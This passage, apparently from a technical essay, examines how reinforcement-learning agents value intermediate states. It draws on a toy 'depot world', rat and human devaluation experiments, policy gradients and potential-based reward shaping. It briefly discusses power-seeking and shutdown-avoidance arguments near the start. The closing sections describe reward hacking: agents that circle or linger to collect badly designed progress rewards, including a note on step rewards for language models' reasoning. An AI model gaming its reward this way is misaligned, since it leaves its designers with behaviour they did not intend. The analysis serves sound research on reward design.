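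Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection to the original theorem. An agent acts on the values it has, so facts about rearranged values are little help in predicting what it will do. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. With enough states, Dreamland contains a copy of every other branch, so going there is the best choice under most rearrangements. Designers could then easily make agents harmless, provided the agents really would go there. But if they wouldn't, because all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

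The objection has force whenever the number of states depends partly on how we describe the environment. Dividing the Lane's outcome into ten rooms with the same contents would give the agent more states to reach but nothing more worth having. The objection has less force when a resource leads to outcomes that differ in reward, as in the example with three independent exits.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but proves that no measure of power in this sense can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. He expects the claim to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

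### Piece values in chess

Chess players treat pieces as resources, and a common rule of thumb counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) defines the reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, whatever pieces are on the board.

With no discounting or draws, the value of a position is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Suppose a chess program wins 80% of its games from positions where it is a queen ahead, and half its games from level positions. The values are 0.6 and 0, so an extra queen is worth 0.6 on average in those positions. There is only one reward function here, but the queen's value is fairly general within the game because it helps in many different positions.

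In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver adapted TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning, for a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves. The program learned its evaluation function while playing on an internet chess server, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days. The rise reflects the whole evaluation function, so it does not measure how much better the program became at judging the worth of pieces.

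Changing the rules is a better way to test whether piece values track usefulness. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Kramnik and colleagues trained AlphaZero, a program that learns only from games against itself, on nine chess variants with small rule changes. They found that the pieces' worth differed between variants, as one would expect if learned piece values reflect how much each piece contributes to winning under the rules in force. But AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch, so the comparison does not show how quickly a trained program would revise its piece values if the rules changed.

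AlphaZero also came to represent familiar chess concepts without being given them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for a broad range of human concepts in its neural network and traced when and where they appeared during training. Detecting a concept such as material in the network would show that the information is available to the program, but the program might use it only to predict who will win.

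A program that assigns a high value to its queen can still give it up. If keeping the queen leads to a position with a value of 0.6 and giving it up leads to a forced checkmate with a value of 1, a program that chooses the higher value gives up the queen. The program might keep the queen if its search stopped before the checkmate and its evaluation relied mostly on counting pieces, but a deeper search or a better evaluation would correct the mistake.

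## Tests that separate a cached estimate from a terminal preference

A chess program that gives up its queen to force checkmate treats the queen as a means to winning. An experimenter can test whether an agent treats the Depot the same way by changing the world so that going there no longer helps, then watching whether the agent still goes. A single test is not enough, because the result depends on how the world changes and what the agent can learn from the change.

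### Four ways to make the Depot useless

Suppose an agent has trained in the version of the world with a Stall, which gives a reward of 0.2. The experimenter then changes something so that the Depot no longer helps. The agent passes the test if it stops using the Depot.

Three agents take each test. The planner has a model of the roads and rewards, and its only objective is reward. The TD learner stores a value for each action, usually takes the action with the highest value, and keeps updating the values with a step size of 0.5. The frozen policy no longer learns and always does what it did at the end of training.

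In the devaluation test, the Goal stops giving reward, and the agent finds this out without travelling there from Start. It is either told or placed at the Goal, where it gets nothing. Back at Start, the planner works out that the Depot road now leads to 0 and goes to the Stall. The TD learner still heads for the Depot, as does the frozen policy. The TD learner's value for the Depot road is still 0.9, because only a trip along that road can change it.

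Extinction uses the same worthless Goal, but the agent learns that it is worthless by going there repeatedly. The planner needs only one trip. The TD learner's value for the Depot road starts to fall one trip late, as in the earlier example, and after five trips it is about 0.17. That is less than the Stall's 0.2, so the learner switches to the Stall, but the frozen policy never does.

A sufficiency test keeps the Goal's reward the same but makes extra supplies unnecessary. Suppose the drive from the Depot to the Goal takes two cans of fuel. Loading a can takes one step, the tank holds two, and an agent that leaves with one can gets stranded and receives nothing. After training, a better engine lets the agent make the drive on one can. With one can on board, leaving now gives a return of 1, while loading the second can delays the reward by a step and gives 0.9. The planner leaves once its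 model includes the new engine. The TD learner still correctly values loading another can at 0.9, but its value of 0 for leaving is out of date. Because loading keeps giving the return it predicts, the learner corrects the value of leaving only if it happens to try leaving with one can. After four tries that value reaches 0.94, and the learner stops loading the second can.

In a bypass test, a direct road opens from Start to the Goal. It gives a return of 1, and the Depot road still gives 0.9. The planner takes the new road once its model includes it. The TD learner again gets exactly what it expects from the Depot road, so it changes only after trying the new one, four times if that value began at 0. (An actor–critic learner would begin to favour the new road after one try, because the try turns out 0.1 better than the critic predicted. But it too has to try.)

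| Test | Planner | TD learner | Frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation | goes to the Stall | goes to the Depot | goes to the Depot |
| Extinction | switches after one trip | switches after five trips | never switches |
| Sufficiency | leaves with one can | loads two until it has tried leaving with one | always loads two |
| Bypass | takes the direct road | uses the Depot until it has tried the direct road | always uses the Depot |

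So an agent acting on a cached value fails the devaluation test but passes the extinction test. The other two tests are less informative about a TD learner because their results depend on how much it explores. For example, an agent that keeps loading fuel it doesn't need may never have learned what happens if it stops.

A planner with a terminal preference might have an objective that gives 0.5 for each arrival at the Depot and 0.5 for each can it loads. When the Goal is worthless, it still prefers the Depot to the Stall. It loads the second can because 0.5 + 0.9 is more than 1, and it ignores the direct road for the same reason. It fails all four tests even though its model of the world is correct, and further experience gives it no reason to change.

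The frozen policy also fails all four, although it may be just a table that gives "Depot road" a high probability. It can't take new facts into account, so it has no considered end, meaning something it would still choose after doing so. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter has to look at how they choose, or switch the policy's learning back on and repeat the extinction test.

An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning, by recognising a situation from training. If training had included days when a sign at Start announced that the Goal was empty, the policy could have learned to go to the Stall when the sign was up, and it would still do so once frozen. A convincing test therefore needs a change that the agent has never encountered.

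### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists developed the devaluation test to settle an old dispute about what a rat learns when it is trained to press a lever for food. As Drummond and Niv (2020) explain, Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, while Edward Tolman held that the animal learns which outcome its action brings. On Tolman's account, a rat should press less if it stops wanting the food or if pressing stops producing it. On Thorndike's account, the link contains no information about the food, so a change in the food's worth can't directly affect it.

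In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion with lithium chloride, which makes a rat nauseous after it eats. When the rats were returned to the lever, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

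No food arrived during this last stage. Psychologists call this testing "in extinction", and here its purpose is to prevent new learning, so they keep the test short. If pellets still came, a rat could learn that pressing the lever now produced something disgusting, and even a TD learner would then press less. These rats had never received a disgusting pellet after pressing the lever, so they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food, as the planner does in the depot example.

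The result changes with practice. Adams (1982) compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing after 100 presses but not after 500. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the standard evidence for habits in rats. A cached value would produce the same insensitivity to devaluation. The experiment gives no evidence that an overtrained rat would keep pressing through weeks without reward.

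Brain damage can make rats either sensitive or insensitive to devaluation, depending on where it occurs. In experiments that Drummond and Niv describe, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, remained sensitive to devaluation after training that made normal rats insensitive. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, were insensitive even when normal rats were sensitive.

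Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain both sets of results with two systems. One searches a tree of possible outcomes, and the other looks up cached values. According to *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition*, the cache stores which action has the higher expected payoff but not which state the action leads to. Using the cache takes less computation, but tree search makes better use of limited experience. Daw and colleagues propose that the system with the more certain estimates controls the choice. This is usually tree search early in training, but can be the cache after hundreds of presses. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* reviews a more recent model in which an animal plans when the gain in accuracy is worth the time and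 effort, rather than when tree search gives the more certain estimates.

On this account, an animal can know that a state leads to nothing without using that knowledge when it acts. An overtrained rat may remember that the pellets made it ill, but the memory is stored in a system that isn't controlling its lever pressing. A terminal preference is supposed to persist despite such knowledge, and the rat does keep pressing, but only because that knowledge doesn't affect its choice. If the tree-search system regained control, the rat would stop.

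### A chain with two steps

*Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan) describes an experiment by Balleine and colleagues that closely resembles the depot example, but with rats. Hungry rats first learned that one action produced a food pellet. They then learned that this action worked only if they performed another action before it. Before the test, half the rats ate their normal food until they were full. The rats received no pellets during the test.

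The full rats performed the first action as often as the hungry ones, but the second much less. In the depot world, they would have kept driving to the Depot but gone on to the Goal much less often. A simple TD learner would have kept up both actions, and a simple planner that knew it wasn't hungry would have dropped both.

Some rats were given a few pellets while full, when they couldn't perform either action. When tested later, also while full, these rats gave up the first action as well. They had never performed it and found the pellets disappointing, so a cached value for it could not have changed. The rats apparently knew that the first action led to pellets, but they valued pellets as much as they had when hungry until they tasted some while full. This resembles the successor representation, in which correcting one reward changes the value of every earlier state that leads to it.

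Dayan's model uses a successor representation for part of the first action's value, alongside an ordinary cached part. In his simulation, re-tasting the food affects the choice only between about the 25th and 75th rounds of training. Before that, the action is still new. Afterwards, the agent chooses it every time, so its advantage over the agent's usual behaviour is close to 0, and Dayan suggests that this is how a habit begins. To explain the second action's immediate drop, he adds a separate, built-in system that evaluates food, and signals close to food, according to the animal's present needs.

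### Rats that chase the signal

The rats in these experiments had to press or pull something to get food. In another kind of experiment, a lever slides into the cage and food then drops into a tray, whatever the rat does. When the lever appears, some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the tray. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and nibble it, even though the food arrives elsewhere. Like the lamp-post on the road to the Goal, the lever comes before the reward but doesn't help cause it.

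Sign-tracking looks more like a preference for an intermediate state than lever-pressing does. In the best-known study of its mechanism, Flagel and colleagues (2011) connected it to temporal-difference (TD) errors by measuring dopamine, a chemical messenger whose brief bursts many neuroscientists identify with those errors. According to *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, they found that over six training sessions the sign-trackers' dopamine response to the lever grew while their response to the food shrank. TD errors move from the Goal to earlier steps in the same way. In the goal-trackers, both responses stayed about the same. Drugs that block dopamine also prevented rats from learning to sign-track, but not from learning to goal-track.

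The goal-trackers had learned that the lever predicted food, since they went to the tray when the lever appeared. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review of this research, treats this as a problem for the view that dopamine carries only prediction errors, because both kinds of rat should then have shown the same shift. Alternatively, dopamine may make a cue attractive beyond what the cue predicts. The two behaviours are less sharply divided than they first seemed, though. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that one family of dopamine receptors, D1, was necessary for learning both, while D2 receptors were necessary only for sign-tracking.

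Sign-trackers and goal-trackers respond differently to devaluation, as a cached account would suggest. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, devaluing the food reduced visits to the tray but not approaches to the lever. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* cites two more studies with similar results and one that contests them. It also cites evidence that sign-trackers are slower to stop responding during extinction.

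To count as a terminal preference, the attraction would have to persist however long the lever kept appearing without food. An attraction that fades slowly could still be a cached estimate, because the TD learner would also take dozens of trips to abandon the Depot if its step size were 0.05 instead of 0.5.

### A cue that changed without learning

Sign-tracking rats also provided some of the strongest evidence against a purely cached account. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with several levers. When one lever appeared, along with a sound, a tube would then squirt a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Another lever predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever,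 sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been in this state, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. The next day, the salt lever appeared again, without any salt. From its first appearance, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted the salt in this state, in which they would later find it pleasant. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. After the rats had had enough sodium for several days, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

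This test is devaluation in reverse, and a TD learner fails it. Every experience with the lever had been bad, so its cached value was still negative. The rats also could not have learned a separate value for sodium shortage, as a learner could with the sign at Start, because they had never been short of sodium before.

Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula that adjusts the learned value at the moment the cue appears:

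Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned worth of the outcome, and κ (kappa) reflects the present state of the body. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, so the adjusted worth equals r. If r is −1 and κ rises to 20, the adjusted worth is about +2. Some adjustment like this must occur, but κ has to be specific to salt, because a general increase in appetite would have made the sugar lever more attractive as well.

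A simpler explanation keeps most of the temporal-difference machinery. A rat could store how much salt the lever predicts separately from what salt is worth to it. If the lever predicts one unit of salt and the current weight on salt is −1, the lever is worth −1. When the body changes the weight to +1, the lever's value immediately becomes +1. The experiment rules out a single stored number that combines the predicted amount of salt with its worth.

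Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe one way to set the weight. The body has a set-point for each need, such as water or salt, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to that set-point. One unit of salt is worth +1 to a rat three units short, because it narrows the gap, and −1 to a rat already at its set-point, because it opens one. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reports that a reinforcement-learning model with this kind of drive term can reproduce how sodium need and the taste of salt combine. A drive term explains why a depleted rat likes salt when it tastes it, but not why the rat approaches the lever before tasting the salt. For that, the rat must also store the prediction of salt separately.

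Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, accept that standard temporal-difference models struggle with instant revaluation, but they show that learning a separate value for each need also causes a problem. Suppose the Depot has one exit to food and another to water, each worth 1, and the agent can take only one. It gives each need a weight of a half. If it has learned the best value for food alone and the best for water alone, both are 1, and their weighted sum is 1. Yet it can get only 0.5, because the two values depend on taking different exits. In one of the paper's simulations, simple addition gives two routes the same value of 5, although the correct values are 3.5 and 4.5. Their remedy penalizes the agent for departing from a default policy and combines the separate values with a different formula. Simple addition overvalues a state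 that leads to many incompatible rewards, so an agent that uses it could overrate the Depot without having any preference for it.

The instant change may also be limited to cues. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in earlier experiments, newly salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived, although others report that rats pressed a lever more if it had a distinctive link with salt. The failures are consistent with the two-step chain, where an action far from the food changed only after a re-tasting. So a rat can be drawn at once to a cue for something it needs and still not take the first step of a plan to get it.

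### The trouble with making habits in people

If repetition turns a planned action into a cached one, it should also do so in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported this effect in 31 volunteers who pressed keys for snacks inside a brain scanner. Sensitivity to devaluation was lower after three days of training than after one. De Wit and colleagues then tried to produce the effect in five experiments, two of them close copies of the original, and failed each time.

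| Task | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Keys to win M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Keys to win M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

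In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, while responses to the other signal fell by 2%. These changes did not differ reliably between people with more training and people with less. In the snack experiments, participants ate one of the foods until they wanted no more, and then pressed less for it whether they had trained for one day or three. Across the three experiments with coins or snacks, the data were about four times as likely if the amount of training made no difference as if it did. The same comparison was inconclusive for the two avoidance experiments.

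The participants did sometimes respond for things they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments, but extra practice didn't make them do it more. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people may form habits and then override them when they are paying attention, and that the noise and stress of a scanner could have weakened this control in the original study. They also point out that rats stay sensitive to devaluation after long training if they have had a choice of actions, as people did in three of the five experiments. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. In one diary study, people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254.

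Researchers can use a person's choices in a separate task to estimate how much they rely on a model and how much on cached values. In the studies that de Wit and colleagues review, reliance on a model predicted how well people adjusted to devaluation, but reliance on cached values did not. This is awkward for the view that habits are cached values, because people who relied more on cached values should then have adjusted less.

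Later experiments have had more success inducing habits through training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who played a phone game for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed despite more practice and more rewards, and reliance on cached values was associated with goal-directed behaviour, the opposite of what the account predicts. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an effect of overtraining within a session of about an hour. The first version of its task excluded about half the participants and an improved version about 30%, and nobody has yet compared the task with other measures of habit. As for planning, *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* found activity in the left prefrontal cortex that reflected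 the outcome a person expected, and stronger encoding there predicted better adjustment to devaluation.

Cues can produce a similar failure without much practice. In experiments that de Wit and colleagues describe, a picture associated with popcorn made people more likely to press the key for popcorn, even when they no longer wanted any. Without the picture, the same people pressed the key for what they did want. In a field study, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. A preference for popcorn itself is an unlikely explanation, since it would have applied in the meeting room too.

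### Functional autonomy as a claim about extinction

Allport's functional autonomy is the claim that a motive can begin as a means to satisfy some need and later sustain itself when that need has gone. Persistence after devaluation is not enough to establish this. Some rats in his survey kept up a habit when full, but a cached value would also persist after satiety had devalued the food. Allport himself accepted that an ordinary conditioned reflex dies out when the food stops. The motives he had in mind must persist through extinction, in someone who keeps acting on them and keeps learning but no longer gets what they originally served.

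By that standard, his examples vary in strength. The sailor turned banker still craves the sea, but he makes no unrewarding voyages that could weaken the craving. He is like an agent whose value for the Depot stays high because it has stopped going there. The secure businessman who keeps working fails a sufficiency test, but he may never have tried stopping, in which case he is like the learner that always loads two cans. The businessman who works himself back into poverty is a stronger example because he has experienced steady losses and still carries on.

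Even then, the work may be bringing him some other reward, such as status or company. His motive would still depend on reward, though a different one, and would fade if that reward stopped. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire set-points for things like financial stability and professional status, much as the body has them for water, so that getting closer to one is rewarding in itself. This would give Allport's idea a mechanism, but it also predicts that someone with a set-point for savings should stop saving on reaching it, whereas Allport's miser never has enough.

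## Value used as a difference and value paid out as reward

Whether training makes the agent linger at the Depot depends partly on how the Depot's value enters the learning rule. In an actor–critic method, the actor learns from the change in value between one state and the next. A designer might instead reward the agent in proportion to a state's value, and a program that learns a reward function from people's choices can do this by accident. The same value, V(Depot) = 1, then has nearly the opposite effect on behaviour.

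### The policy gradient and its baseline

Most modern actors are functions with many adjustable parameters. Training nudges the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, which is called the policy gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write it as

g = E[ Σ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

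The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and E is the average over episodes. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the expected return after taking the action minus the policy's average return from that state. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

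Here V(s) serves as a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1. For any baseline b(s), summing over the actions gives

Σ π(a | s) b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the fact that π times the gradient of log π is the gradient of π. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* derives the result in the same way and explains that training programs subtract a baseline because this makes individual updates less noisy, so the policy learns faster and more steadily.

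Suppose the agent at the Depot can either go on to the Goal or stay for a step with no reward. An untrained actor picks each with probability 0.5. V(Depot) then satisfies V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9V, which gives about 0.909. Going has a value of 1, and staying has a value of 0.9 × 0.909, or about 0.818. If the actor has a single parameter that controls the odds of going, ∇ log π is 0.5 for going and −0.5 for staying, and the updates are as follows.

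| Baseline | Update after going | Update after staying | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.409 | 0.045 |
| V(Depot) = 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 100 | −49.5 | 49.591 | 0.045 |

On average, all three baselines push the actor by the same amount towards going. With a baseline of 100, each update is about a thousand times too large, but the errors point in opposite directions and cancel over many visits. So if the critic badly overrates the Depot, and the training program uses that estimate only as a baseline there, the mistake slows learning but doesn't make staying more attractive.

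Once the actor has learned to go every time, V(Depot) is 1. The advantage of going is 1 − 1 = 0, and the advantage of staying is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The agent gets no reward for being in a high-value state. Staying delays the reward by one step, and the discount for that step produces the −0.1.

### Intermediate values cancel along a path

An actor usually has to learn from estimates of the advantage, and the simplest estimate is the TD error. Schulman and colleagues show that the TD error equals the advantage on average if the critic's values are correct, but is biased if they aren't. This is because the TD error uses the value of the next state, which depends on what the agent did, as well as the value of the present state, which is only a baseline.

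A wrong value for an intermediate state can still do little harm if the training program adds up the errors along a path. For two steps, with rewards r₁ and r₂, the discounted sum is

δ₀ + γδ₁ = [r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)]

The middle state's value appears once as γV(s₁) and once as −γV(s₁), so it drops out and leaves

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − V(s₀)

Adding a third step would cancel V(s₂) in the same way. After k steps, the sum is

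r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s_k) − V(s₀)

Only the first and last values remain in the sum. If the episode has ended, the last value is 0, so the sum is the return minus the estimate at the start.

Suppose the critic wrongly gives the Depot a value of 50, while V(Start) is still 0.9. The move from Start to the Depot has an error of 0.9 × 50 − 0.9 = 44.1, which makes the move look much better than expected. The move from the Depot to the Goal has an error of 1 − 50 = −49, or −44.1 when discounted by one step. The errors for the whole trip therefore sum to 0, which means that the agent did as well as expected and the Depot's wrong value did not affect the total.

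By the same arithmetic, an agent gains nothing by going in circles. If a path returns to its starting state after k steps without collecting any reward, its discounted value differences sum to γ^k V(s) − V(s), which is negative whenever V(s) is positive. For example, when V(Depot) is 1, staying at the Depot for two steps gives −0.1 − 0.09 = −0.19, or 0.81 − 1.

But the last value doesn't always vanish. Training programs often collect experience in fixed-length stretches called rollouts, and a rollout can stop while the agent is at the Depot. The Depot's value then stands in for all the reward the agent has yet to collect. If that value is 1, the sum for the move from Start is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, which is correct. If it is 50, the sum is 44.1, with no later step to cancel it. Using 0 at the cut-off, as though the episode had ended there, would make the sum −0.9, which is too low, and the actor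 would learn to avoid a good road. Longer rollouts reduce the problem, since discounting multiplies the last value by 0.9 after one step but by only 0.12 after twenty.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained large neural networks. When the only reward lies at the end of a long task, it is tempting to add rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The added rewards can also change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked a particular form. In the safe form, the designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

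r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged because the intermediate potentials cancel along any path. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy and so can't favour one over another. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other reward transformation, apart from rescaling, can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some environment.

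The requirement about the end of the episode matters for the same reason that the last value of a rollout does. Suppose the Stall has a potential of 1 and the Goal has a potential of 0. Going from Start to the Stall now earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, less Φ(Start), while the trip through the Depot still earns 0.9, less Φ(Start). The best policy has changed because the episode ends at the Stall, so no later step subtracts the Stall's potential.

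The critic's values make a natural potential. With Φ = V, the shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the TD error. For the depot world, where V(Start) is 0.9 and V(Depot) is 1, the shaped rewards are:

| Move | Reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Depot | 0 | 0 |
| Start to Stall | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Depot to Goal | 1 | 0 |
| Staying at the Depot | 0 | −0.1 |

An agent with this reward function no longer needs to look ahead. The best action in each state has a shaped reward of 0, and every other action has a negative reward equal to its shortfall from the best one. The Depot's value enters the rewards only as a difference between two states, and no reward in the table makes it worthwhile to stay there.

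A potential also has no lasting influence on what the agent learns to pursue. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates. Suppose the Depot has a potential of 0.6, every other state has 0, and the step size is 0.5. A shaped learner whose action values start at 0 gets a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on its first trip from the Depot to the Goal, and raises its value for that action to 0.2. A second learner gets no shaping but starts with a value of 0.6 for every action at the Depot. It gets the ordinary reward of 1, has the same error of 0.4, and raises its value for the action to 0.8.

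The two values will keep differing by exactly 0.6 as long as the learners have the same experiences. The gap is the same for every action at the Depot, so it doesn't affect which action ranks highest there, and Wiewiora showed that the learners behave indistinguishably under a broad category of policies. A potential for the Depot therefore works like an initial guess about how useful the Depot is. If the Goal stops giving reward, experience gradually removes the guess, as it would any other cached value.

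### A shaped reward can go out of date

All this assumes that someone recomputes the difference whenever the agent moves. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) examines what happens when a program stores the result instead. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer an expert's reward function from demonstrations of the expert's behaviour. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so demonstrations of that policy can't show whether the expert's reward was shaped. The program may recover the true reward or any shaped version of it.

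In the world where it was learned, a shaped version does no harm and may even speed up training. Trouble comes if the program stores the reward as a function of the state and the action, because γΦ(s′) depends on where the action leads. Writing T(s, a) for that next state, the stored reward is

r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

If an action later leads to a different state, the stored number still includes the potential of the state it used to lead to.

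Suppose the left-hand road from Start leads to the Depot and the right-hand road leads to the Stall. The stored rewards are 0 for turning left and −0.7 for turning right. Then the two roads swap destinations, and an engineer trains a new agent from scratch.

| Action at Start | Stored reward | Reward recomputed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Left (now to the Stall) | 0 | −0.7 |
| Right (now to the Depot) | −0.7 | 0 |

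With the stored rewards, the new agent learns to turn left, reaches the Stall and gets a true reward of 0.2. With recomputed rewards, it turns right and earns a return of 0.9. The agent with stored rewards has learned to repeat an old turn, not to seek the Depot, because the reward function now reflects the expert's actions instead of the expert's goal.

The remedy is to keep reward and value in separate functions. In the method that Fu and colleagues call AIRL, a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, the agent trains on a reward that is higher for steps that look like the expert's, and the two take turns improving. The classifier's score for a step has the form

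g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g depends only on the state and h can absorb any shaping. If the environment is not random and the true reward depends only on the state, the best solution makes g equal to the true reward and h equal to the optimal value function, each up to a constant. They also proved that only a reward that depends on the state alone can give the right policy however the environment's transitions change. If the expert's own reward is of this kind and the states are suitably connected, a state-only reward that explains the expert's choices in one environment will carry over to all the others.

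The first experiment used small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, in which acting from one particular state gave a reward of 1. The version that learned a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while the version whose reward also depended on the action learned something close to the advantage function. When the transitions changed, an agent trained on the state-only reward did as well as possible, but one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random.

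In a second experiment, an agent had to get round a wall in a maze. The gap was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently, because the other rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked. In a third experiment, the demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Training on the state-only reward produced a new crawling gait with an average score of 130.3 over five runs, while a policy copied from the intact robot scored −58.8. The recovered reward therefore transferred to the altered robot, but a policy trained on the true reward scored much higher, at 315.5.

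### Paying for the Depot itself

A much simpler mistake is to leave out the subtraction. Suppose a designer knows that the Depot has a value of 1 and decides to give the agent a reward of 1 for each step it stays there. Going on to the Goal still gives 1 and ends the episode. An agent that stays forever now has a return of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

against 1 for leaving. Leaving later doesn't help, since each extra step at the Depot adds more than the delay costs.

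The agent can prefer staying at the Depot even if the reward for staying is much smaller than the Depot's full value. If staying gives a reward of c per step, staying forever is worth 10c, so the agent prefers it to leaving when c exceeds 0.1. Potential-based shaping with Φ = V uses the value as a difference, so it would add 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 for staying, which has the same size as this threshold but the opposite sign. A designer who gives the value itself as reward has in effect kept the first term and dropped the second.

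Under this reward, an agent that learns to stay at the Depot has made no error. A critic trained on the reward would settle on a value of 10 for the Depot, the correct prediction, and leaving would have an advantage of 1 − 10 = −9. Staying at the Depot has become the task, much as capturing pieces becomes the task for a chess program rewarded for captures. Neither closing the road to the Goal nor any amount of further training on the same reward would change the agent's behaviour.

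*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known early case, in which an agent was trained to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal. At one stage the agent received reward for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles. According to Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, these were circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent earned reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal. With a potential based on distance, it would have lost as much reward on the other half, so a full lap would have gained it nothing.

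Rewarding progress directly is still common, even though the safe form has been known since 1999. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that carry no guarantee of preserving the best policy. These rewards often work because the robot cannot gain extra reward by lingering or circling. In the original depot world, the agent could not stay at the Depot, so a reward for arriving there would also have left the best route unchanged. Anyone who rewards a language model for each step of its reasoning has to consider whether the model could collect the reward without getting closer to an answer.

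### A three-state example

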